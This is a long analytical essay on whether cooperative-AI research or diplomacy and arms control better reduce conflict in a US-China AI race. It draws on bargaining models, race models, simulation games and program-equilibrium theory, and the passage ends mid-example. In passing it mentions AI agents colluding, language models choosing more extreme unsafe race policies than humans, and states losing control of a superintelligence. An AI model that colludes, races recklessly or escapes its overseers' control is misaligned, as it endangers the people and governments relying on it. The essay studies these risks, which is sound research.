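# Can cooperative-AI research reduce conflict between states in an AI race, or do diplomacy and arms control matter more?

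## What is being compared, and what would it mean to lower the cost of an AI race?

An AI race is a competition between states, above all the United States and China, to be first to build or deploy the most capable artificial intelligence. The competition can do harm whoever wins. A state that fears falling behind may attack or sabotage its rival. Both states may neglect safety to save time, and both may spend heavily without becoming more secure. The cost of the race is the expected harm that the competition adds in these ways.

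Two groups of people hope to lower that cost. One works on cooperative AI, which is AI research meant to help people, institutions and machines find and keep agreements that benefit them all. Its products include commitment devices, which prevent a party from breaking a promise, penalize it for doing so, or make the breach visible. They also include software that could act as a mediator, a third party that helps rivals settle but can't impose terms. The other group favors the older tools of diplomacy and arms control: summits, hotlines that link governments directly in a crisis, treaties that limit weapons or dangerous technology, and verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

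The groups overlap. A sensor that monitors a data centre is engineering, but it is of little use until diplomats negotiate the right to install it. A treaty with inspections is itself a commitment device. For someone choosing a career or allocating a grant, the practical question is where a little more effort would change the most.

### Cooperative AI and its original purpose

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at Oxford and the AI company DeepMind, set out the programme for the field. It defines cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. This definition largely excludes alignment, the effort to make an AI system want what its owner intends. Cooperative AI research takes each party's aims as given and studies how parties with partly conflicting aims can reach and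 keep a good agreement.

Dafoe and colleagues thought that their own discipline had neglected cooperation. Many of its famous successes were in chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to cooperate on. Using a rough keyword count, they found that around 10 to 15 per cent of machine-learning papers' citations of multi-agent work were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers.

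The paper sorts the skills needed for cooperation into four groups: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. One of its examples, preparing for a pandemic, involves states. Governments have to understand one another's risks and resources well enough to agree on a fair way to split the costs. They have to communicate reliably about things they might prefer to hide, such as an outbreak at home. They have to honor their commitments even when every government wants to keep its medical supplies for itself. Institutions are the rules and bodies that support all this, from informal norms to courts.

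The paper mentions security between states mainly to explain why cooperative AI matters. Dafoe and colleagues list disarmament and avoiding nuclear war among the problems with trillions of dollars or millions of lives at stake, but they write in the same passage that such global problems "will not immediately be the focal problems" of the field.

Another founding document, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), has even less to do with diplomacy. It sets out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies worst-case outcomes from AI. The agenda's goal is to avoid conflict between transformative AI systems, meaning systems that change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

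Recent cooperative-AI work has mostly been about AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk currently focuses on harmful propensities in AI systems and cooperation failures between them, according to its *About us* page. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the dangers of interacting AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A 2026 policy document, described in the Foundation's *New Memo* announcement, calls for standard identifiers for AI agents, test environments in which agents interact with other systems, and continuous monitoring.

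Applying this research to governments is therefore an extension that needs justifying. The best available argument is that the underlying theory is the same, since Dafoe and colleagues and Clifton both took their account of why rational parties fight from political scientists writing about states. A method that solves the problem for two machines might, with luck, solve it for two governments. Clifton also allows that cooperation could fail catastrophically among human actors who merely use powerful AI tools.

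However, software has properties that governments lack. Clifton expects AI to change what makes a promise credible, partly because AI systems may be able to modify themselves and verify parts of each other's internal workings. A rival cannot inspect a government's decision-making in this way, and the next government can reverse its decisions. Results about programs that inspect each other seem to apply to states only where they hand decisions to such programs, or where the promise concerns something a machine can check, such as what a data centre is running.

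### Why rivals fail to strike a deal

The shared theory is the bargaining model of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when, because war is costly, there should be some peaceful settlement beforehand that would leave both sides better off than fighting. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that in widely used international relations textbooks, this approach has displaced the older view that states fight because victory is worth the losses.

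In a simple example of the model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the war costs A 15 and B 10. A can therefore expect 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both states prefer any split that gives A between 45 and 70 to fighting, and these splits make up the bargaining range. In Fearon's notation, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two states' costs of war as fractions of the prize.

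The width of the range, 25, is the sum of the two costs of war. Changing A's strength moves the range up or down, which changes who gets more, but does not close it. On this view, military strength or weakness alone cannot explain a war between rational states. For war to occur, something has to stop them from reaching or keeping a deal inside the range. Fearon considers three candidates: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

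**Private information** is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Suppose B doesn't know how strong A's forces are and believes that A would win only three times in ten. B then expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war and will offer A at most 40, which is less than the 45 that A can get by fighting. A could tell B that it is stronger than B thinks, but B has little reason to believe this, because a weak A would say the same in the hope of a better deal.

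Fearon's example is Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Many Russians thought little of the Japanese military. The Japanese government could not change their minds by announcing that its forces were good, and explaining how it planned to win might have made winning harder. A state with unreleased AI systems could well face the same problem, since proving what they can do may also show a rival how to copy or counter them.

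But better information does not always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders began the decade unsure of Hitler's aims, and as they learned more, they grew more confident that he was an adversary they were unwilling to satisfy. If ignorance had been the only problem, learning more should have made war less likely.

**A commitment problem** arises when a deal would suit both sides now but one of them will later gain by breaking it. Suppose, for the same two states, that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 next year, perhaps because its AI programme is about to pull ahead.

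| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning a war | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| What A expects from fighting | 45 | 75 |
| What B expects from fighting | 30 | 0 |
| Shares for A that both prefer to war | 45 to 70 | 75 to 100 |

The two ranges do not overlap. Next year A will accept nothing below 75, so B can expect at most 25 if it waits, but 30 if it fights now. B attacks unless A can commit to leaving B at least 30.

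A would be glad to bind itself, because war this year is worth 45 to A, while a lasting settlement that gave B its 30 would be worth 70. Neither side is mistaken about anything. But once A has grown stronger, a war would bring it 75, which is 5 more than the settlement. A mere threat might bring it the whole prize, because B would by then expect nothing from fighting. A commitment device can be far from perfect and still work, as long as it makes A lose more by breaking its promise than it gains. That gain is between 5 and 30, depending on how much A could extract by threatening B.

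These figures leave out what B receives before the shift. In Fearon's full model, A can try to prevent war by giving B the entire prize until the shift arrives, but B may still attack. If the first year accounts for a tenth of the prize's total value and A bargains as hard as it can afterwards, B gets 10 from the first year and nothing later, while fighting at once is still worth 30.

This is a preventive attack, one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, and need not fear being attacked. He also shows that such a war requires the expected shift in power to be large relative to the declining state's cost of fighting. In the example, if A's chance had risen only to 0.8, both states would have done better in both years with a split giving A between 65 and 70 than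 with war.

A similar problem arises when striking first improves the odds. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does. A now needs at least 55 to keep the peace and B needs at least 40, so the range of deals both sides prefer to war shrinks from 25 to 5. Fearon doubts that this effect often causes a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he does not find that they thought one side would want to attack whatever the terms. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range and make other problems harder to solve.

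Powell traces preventive wars, first-strike wars and wars over stakes that affect future bargaining power to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. His example of such a stake is the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced computer chips may be another, because a state that gives way on chips today could be weaker in the next dispute.

**Indivisible stakes** are the weakest of the three explanations. If a dispute has only two possible outcomes, both may fall outside the bargaining range. The immediate quarrel behind the Franco-Prussian war was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and apparently nobody proposed alternating between two kings. But Fearon notes that states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, and could even draw lots.

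In the running example, a lottery that gave A the whole prize with probability 0.6 would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 45 and 30 from war. Clifton imagines a version in which two countries agree to accept an outcome drawn at random from a war simulator that both trust. The loser may refuse to honor the result, and for this reason Powell concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem. If Powell is right, the obstacle to agreement over a decisive technology is whether the winner can be held to a promise to share the benefits, even though being first can look like a prize that no one can share.

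The model's limits also apply to any argument built on it. Lake and Wan consider doubts about whether decision-makers are rational to be its major challenge. Fearon set aside two other explanations of war: leaders who are biased or irrational, and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He thought the second explanation was very important in practice. Better commitment devices do little to restrain leaders of this second kind.

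### The separate costs of a race

The most dramatic cost is war or sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but it gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Strikes on data centres might, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons.

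These reasons are not equally strong. Disbelief in advanced AI protects the peace only until a government starts to take the technology seriously. Nuclear weapons are a stronger restraint because, in the bargaining model, they make war so destructive that even a large shift in power can leave deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Covert sabotage would hurt the attacker less than war, so it is the more likely form of attack and perhaps the first step towards something worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also addresses the fear behind such attacks. It adapts models by Fearon and Powell to examine how a state about to gain a decisive advantage could signal that it would not abuse that advantage.

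**Neglected safety** can result from a race even if no state attacks another. If each state believes the other will deploy a powerful system first, each has a reason to skip tests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model in which rivals race to deploy even though each expects a net loss once the damage from misaligned AI is included, because the advantage of leading outweighs the prospect of loss. The result depends on the model's assumptions about payoffs, but the logic is easy to recognise.

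The harm from rushing an unsafe AI system into use fits the bargaining model less neatly than the harm from war does. Two states that dispute territory know what a war would destroy, but two states rushing an unsafe system into use may not believe they have anything to lose, and then neither has a reason to bargain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also observes that disbelief makes a preventive war less likely but makes this problem worse. Much of the harm could fall on countries that are not in the race and have no part in the bargaining.

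**Wasted spending** is the most certain cost, since states pay it even when nothing goes wrong. Coe and Dalton (2023) describe arming as a costly diversion of labour and capital from the economy to the military. They find that comprehensive international efforts to limit arming are rare, and have occurred only among the major powers between the two world wars and between the superpowers at the start of the Cold War.

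The problem is usually modeled as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Clifton's version, each state loses 1 if both hold back and 2 if both arm. If only one arms, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and end up worse off than if neither had. More information would not help, because both already know everything. Dafoe and colleagues point out that it would help if one state committed to hold back if and only if the other does. The other state would then be choosing between losing 1 and losing 2, so it would hold back.

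Arms spending also affects the risk of war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. According to the abstract that the University of Oxford published for a talk on the paper, a state that arms to deter a rival gets less value from living with the status quo, which sets off a loop. Powell describes a related danger, that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

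The cost of an AI race is harder to measure than that of a missile race because a data centre, unlike a missile, can serve hospitals and businesses as well as an army. The cost of the race includes only the spending that a state would forgo if its rival did too.

A tool can lower one of these costs without changing the others. A hotline, for example, may stop a false alarm from turning into a war without slowing the race. Lowering one cost may even raise another, for instance if two states that no longer fear attack feel free to compete harder. To evaluate a claim that a tool "reduces conflict", we therefore need to know which cost it reduces.

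### Leverage

The leverage of a piece of work is how much it lowers the cost of the race, compared with what would have happened without it. For a tool that nobody would otherwise supply, it is the product of three terms:

*leverage = chance that the tool is ready in time × chance that both states adopt it × reduction in cost if they do*

If others would have built the tool anyway, only the difference that the extra work makes to the product counts.

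Suppose, for illustration, that the whole cost of the race is 100. A device that could bind a leading state might remove 40 of that, but if it has a 20 per cent chance of being ready in time and a 5 per cent chance of adoption, its leverage is the product of the three numbers, 0.4. A crisis line might remove only 2, but if it has a 90 per cent chance of being ready and a 50 per cent chance of adoption, its leverage is 0.9, more than twice as much.

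Researchers are usually best placed to judge whether a tool will be ready and what it would do, but the chance that it will be adopted is easier to overlook. The Center on Long-Term Risk's main bargaining proposal is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Such changes should be easy to accept, yet the group's *Research* page says they "aren't guaranteed to be adopted in practice". That statement is about AI systems. Governments are unlikely to be easier to persuade, because they have voters and generals to satisfy and they remember broken promises.

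The last term can also be negative. Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperative skills overlap with coercive ones, since a device that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. They suggest that multilateral devices, which take effect only when several parties consent, may favour cooperation more than devices that one party can use alone. The size of the problem is still unknown, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has given Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop ways of measuring coercive capabilities in AI systems.

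The terms also depend on one another. States may be most willing to sign the agreements that bind them least, so a high chance of adoption can be a sign of a small effect. Because the terms are multiplied together, technical and political work can each make the other more valuable. If diplomats raised the binding device's chance of adoption from 5 to 15 per cent, its leverage would triple to 1.2 and exceed that of the crisis line, without any change to the device.

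## How much safer would a race be if rivals could see or bind each other?

The last factor in leverage is how much safer a tool would make the race if both states adopted it. Formal models and simulations give a rough idea of this, whoever supplies the tool, but they can't provide forecasts because nobody has measured their inputs. They show that a race can become more dangerous when each rival learns how capable the other is, but usually becomes safer when each can see whether the other is keeping a promise.

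### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. The teams could be companies or states. The race has four steps:

1. Each team receives a capability at random, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
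3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that hurts every team equally.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity between the teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

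Suppose two teams have enmity 1, and both know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.0. If the leader chose complete safety, it would score 0.5, and the laggard could beat it with a safety level just under 0.5. The laggard would take that risk because losing is worth nothing to it. So the leader cuts its own safety to 0.5 and scores 1.0, which the laggard could match only by taking no precautions at all. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

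Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, the race gets more dangerous as the teams learn more. A strong team that knows only its own capability can be careful, since it will probably win anyway, so a reckless team wins only when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams with similar capabilities will also push each other to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. But in the bottom row, where there is less enmity and skill matters less, public knowledge lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent.

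Enmity matters more than this kind of openness when µ is 2. Halving enmity cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent if capabilities are public and from 33 to 19 per cent if they are private. The number of rivals matters too. With five teams instead of two, the three figures in the top row become 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

A commitment device that held both teams to complete safety would reduce every figure in the table to zero. Whether both would accept it depends on what they already know. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2 again, a team of capability 1 that knows only its own capability wins half the time with or without the device. Without the device, its AI works in only half of those wins, so the team would benefit from signing. Once both capabilities are public, the weaker team knows that it will lose, and at enmity 1 it gains nothing from making the winner safer.

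The leader would then have to offer something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards for leading are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate.

### When seeing a rival's capability helps

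Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but added luck. For two states, the chance that the one with the higher score wins is

*1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))*

where the lead is the difference in scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 62 per cent when it is 5 and 88 per cent when it is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

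States have less reason to cut corners when luck plays a larger part in the race, which corresponds to a lower m. If two states know they are equally capable, the equilibrium safety level is 2 divided by the product of m and the enmity, capped at 1, which is complete safety. At an enmity of 0.9, both states choose a safety level of 1 when m is 2, 0.44 when m is 5, and 0.22 when m is 10.

This affects whether openness makes a race safer. When capabilities are public, states compete less if they find they are far apart and harder if they find they are close. In a simulation with enmity 0.9 and µ 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above it. When m is about 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

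The advice depends on how clear the path to the technology is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early on and rises as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could predict accurately when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought in 2023 that human-level AI was still decades away, which would favour openness. If it is close and each extra step clearly matters, the same model favours keeping capabilities private.

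Their historical evidence is less convincing than the model. They argue that the United States built missiles quickly after 1957 because it wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. But by their own figures, the United States had 40 missiles when it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4, and it had more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up came after the United States had discovered its mistake. The case also concerns how fast a state armed, which is a poor guide to how careful it was.

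In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's system can, which seems closer to a world where several states deploy AI. These races look more dangerous because each state benefits less from its own caution and so takes less care.

Knowing more can also be dangerous outside races. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games between an attacker and a defender in which a well-informed AI tries to help the defender but leaves it worse off. The defender would do better if the AI could commit beforehand to revealing nothing, but the AI's silence is not credible without such a commitment.

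None of this counts against inspections that only check whether a state has kept a promise. In both race models, information means knowledge of capability, and a state never sees its rival's safety level before choosing its own. So neither model includes the information an inspector would provide by confirming that a state has run the tests it agreed to run. However, an inspection may also reveal capabilities.

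### Enforcement or assurance?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set out a simpler model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. Neither knows the other's choice. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

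The country that wins the race receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The expected payoffs are then:

| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 20 |
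|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 56 for it, 24 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 40 each |

With a cost of 10, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma like the one over arms spending. Both countries accelerate and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 by both holding back. With a cost of 20, a country prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, but it accelerates if it expects its rival to accelerate, since 40 is better than 24. This is a coordination game with two equilibria.

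The change comes when c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B). This quantity, which we can call the temptation, is the value of the increased chance of finishing first, and it is 16 in the example. Sharing the benefits of AGI would reduce it by narrowing the gap between A and B, and anything that made acceleration less effective would reduce it too.

The model may make racing look more stable than it is, because it assumes the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that joins a race adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. If the second country's acceleration added another 20 to the cost, that country would get 20 by joining and 24 by holding back, so it would hold back even while its rival raced.

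In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, belongs in the second column. They adopt the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care most about survival. On those assumptions, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. A state that lost control of the system would face something stronger than any army. Even if the state kept control, a few people could use the system to overthrow its government. Informed states would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would race only if they expected others to, a situation Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

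The distinction affects which tools are worth having. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a country that is certain its rival will hold back still gains 6 by accelerating, so an agreement needs a penalty for cheating greater than 6. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, so inspections that assure each of the other's restraint can be enough without a penalty. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any realistic commitment device could change what states prefer when their survival is at stake. If they are right, the tools worth working on are those that provide assurance.

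In the RAND model, a country should hold back if its confidence that the rival will do the same is greater than the temptation divided by the cost. With a temptation of 16, it needs to be more than 80 per cent sure if the cost is 20, and more than 40 per cent sure if the cost is 40. If the cost is below 16, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again, and no degree of confidence is enough.

In Katzke and Futerman's own example, a state needs far less confidence in its rival. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one left behind gets 0. (Their table appears to swap the last two payoffs.) A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11 per cent. So even if the race is a trust dilemma, verification might have to be very good or might barely matter, depending on how bad the race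 would be.

They also describe a case in which restraint fails. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. An agreement could change this decision by bringing the 20 per cent below 10, even if some suspicion remained.

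Detection can help even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, if the race lasts long enough. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Suppose that both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. With the payoffs for a cost of 10, and ignoring any benefits from AI before AGI, a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round gives a country that cheats a 10 per cent chance of getting 66 before its rival responds and a 90 per cent chance of ending up with 50. Its average is 51.6, compared with 60 from holding back. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds is above 62.5 per cent. Fast detection can therefore partly substitute for enforcement, but it deters cheating less when AGI is close.

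Which game the United States and China are playing depends partly on what their leaders believe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI is a later one. In its formula, a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out disaster, so the result that both states race is unsurprising.

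*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. It treats the cost of misaligned superintelligence as an objective quantity, and its authors expect the case for a moratorium to change if states held different beliefs about that cost. Two governments could still race when both would be better off holding back, if only one of them knows it. In that case, better evidence about the dangers might do more good than a new way of enforcing promises.

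### Forty-three simulated races

People may not behave as these models assume. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. In this role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, players usually form four teams, two for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions, some of them in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice.

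Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

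No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This is striking because many players worked on AI risk or were training to do so. But a game puts no lives at risk, and players who know it is about to end have little reason to protect their reputations.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that good outcomes almost always required coordination. They came to think that agreements guaranteeing each state's autonomy after advanced AI arrived were often necessary, because a state that expected to lose its independence had reason to attack. This fits the bargaining model's account of preventive attacks.

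The study is weak evidence about the effect of any particular tool. It draws on the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, so their portrayal of the Chinese government was largely a Western one. The rules made cheating harder when verification was better, so we can't learn from the games whether verification works.

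Language models may be poor substitutes for people in such games, though they could play them thousands of times. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests language models in a repeated race between companies, in which an unsafe step brings 50 per cent more progress than a safe one but adds to the risk of losing everything. Leading models followed more extreme policies than human players did.

### What could be measured in a real race

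Safety effort is the closest real counterpart to the safety level in the models. Researchers could track how much staff time and computing power developers spend on safety, how long they test a system before release, and how often they delay one. Delays are probably the most informative, since they show what a developer will give up for safety. Developers can more easily relabel other spending as safety spending, and in Intelligence Rising, companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. But a new law, a recent accident or a system that is harder to test could also explain a longer delay after two states sign an agreement.

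Crises are easier to recognise, but they are too rare for us to learn much from them. Suppose two states have a serious crisis once every five years on average, and a hotline would halve the rate. Over ten years, the expected number would fall from two to one. Even without the hotline, there would be about a 41 per cent chance of at most one crisis. States also tend to set up hotlines after a scare or when relations are improving, and either could affect the number of later crises, with or without a hotline.

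Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the evidence on whether arms races lead to war as mixed. Early studies found that wars tended to follow rapid arming. Sample (1997) later found the same for most arms races, but not for those that involved nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. A race between the United States and China could well be one of these exceptions.

Forecasts can help assess an agreement without waiting for rare events such as wars. Forecasters could estimate the probability of war between the United States and China if the two sign the agreement, and again if they don't. But states on good terms are more likely to sign, so a lower estimate with the agreement may be due entirely to the better relationship. Estimates of 2 per cent with the agreement and 4 per cent without it therefore wouldn't show that signing halves the risk.

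To isolate the effect of one tool, such as inspections, researchers would need to assign it at random among many similar pairs of rivals. They could do this with groups of players in a game, but that would measure how inspections affect people's behavior when no country is at stake.

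## Can AI research give states a way to make promises that hold?

In the bargaining example, B attacked because it could not trust A to leave it a share once A grew stronger. Cooperative-AI researchers have proposed several devices that might make a promise to share believable. The best understood work between programs that can read each other's code. Others are meant for governments, but they work only to the extent that a government acts through software a rival can check.

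### Programs that read each other

In a program game, also called an open-source game, each player leaves its decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by changing only its own.

In a version of the arms-spending game described earlier, each state can submit one of three programs. The first always holds back, the second always arms, and the third, "match", holds back if the rival's code is identical to its own and otherwise arms. The table gives A's loss, then B's.

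| A's program | B always holds back | B always arms | B matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold back | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Always arm | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Match | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both states submit "match", each loses 1. If A switched to the program that always arms, B's program would find different code and arm too, so A would lose 2. If A switched to always holding back, it would lose 3. Neither state has a reason to change, so mutual restraint is stable, unlike in the ordinary game. Mutual arming is still stable too, so reading each other's code makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee that the states will choose it.

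*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea of the matching program to papers from 1984 and 1988. The approach is brittle because two programs that always behave alike will still arm against each other if their code differs by one character. Rival governments are unlikely to run identical software.

A more flexible program holds back only if it can prove, using a proof of limited length, that the rival's program will hold back against it. A rival can't exploit this program, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. When the program meets its own copy, each copy's choice depends on the other's, which seems circular. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that both copies can still hold back. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here, a proof that both programs hold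 back would cause both to hold back, so the system can prove that they do.

Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that this works if the programs may search for long enough proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put the result into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the mathematics is secure. But researchers have only begun to study whether AI systems in use would behave this way. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in games of this kind.

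### Revealing a secret without losing by it

In the arms-spending game, both sides know all the relevant facts. But a state that is hiding something may need a promise from its rival before it can safely reveal the truth.

Suppose again that B underestimates A. B offers at most 40, and A can get 45 by fighting. A could let B's inspectors see how strong its forces are, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. If B has to guess the site, a surprise attack isn't worth the risk, because B would gain 10 if it guessed right and lose 15 if it guessed wrong. Once B knows the site, it will attack, and A will lose 30. The best split A could hope for after an inspection is 70, so the attack would leave it with 40 at most. A does better to keep the inspectors out and fight for the 45.

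In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) use a similar example to show why being able to disclose a secret may not prevent a war. They propose a device that controls both what a party reveals and what it does. A's device would admit the inspectors only if B's device already committed B to an agreed split and to not exploiting the weak point. If B submitted any other device, A's device would reveal nothing and punish B.

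They prove that such devices let the parties sustain any feasible outcome in which each expects at least as much as it could secure if the others set out to punish it. These outcomes include the efficient ones, which no alternative could improve for one party without hurting another. In ordinary bargaining, private information can make full efficiency impossible, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved.

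The result rests on strong assumptions. A party can prove its secret or stay silent, but it can't fake evidence. Each party's device can respond to the other's. Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is and can see a random signal that nobody can manipulate, which they can use to coordinate or draw lots. Di Giovanni and Clifton say such abilities are out of reach for current systems and present the theorem as an upper limit on cooperation.

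For governments, the hardest part is probably B's promise not to use what it learns. A human inspector who has seen the weak point cannot forget it, but a program could compare two secrets, report whether a deal exists and then be deleted.

### Agreements that leave the bargaining position alone

Two parties that can make binding commitments may still fail to agree because they disagree about what would happen without a deal. Safe Pareto improvements, which benefit every party whatever its original strategy, are meant to avoid this problem.

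*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve, and the worst outcome occurs if both dare.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
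| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If each player is sure that the other will swerve, each expects 5. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. It would never do this unprompted, since swerving always gives it more. The two players' payoffs can total at most 8, so no fixed deal can give both the 5 they expect.

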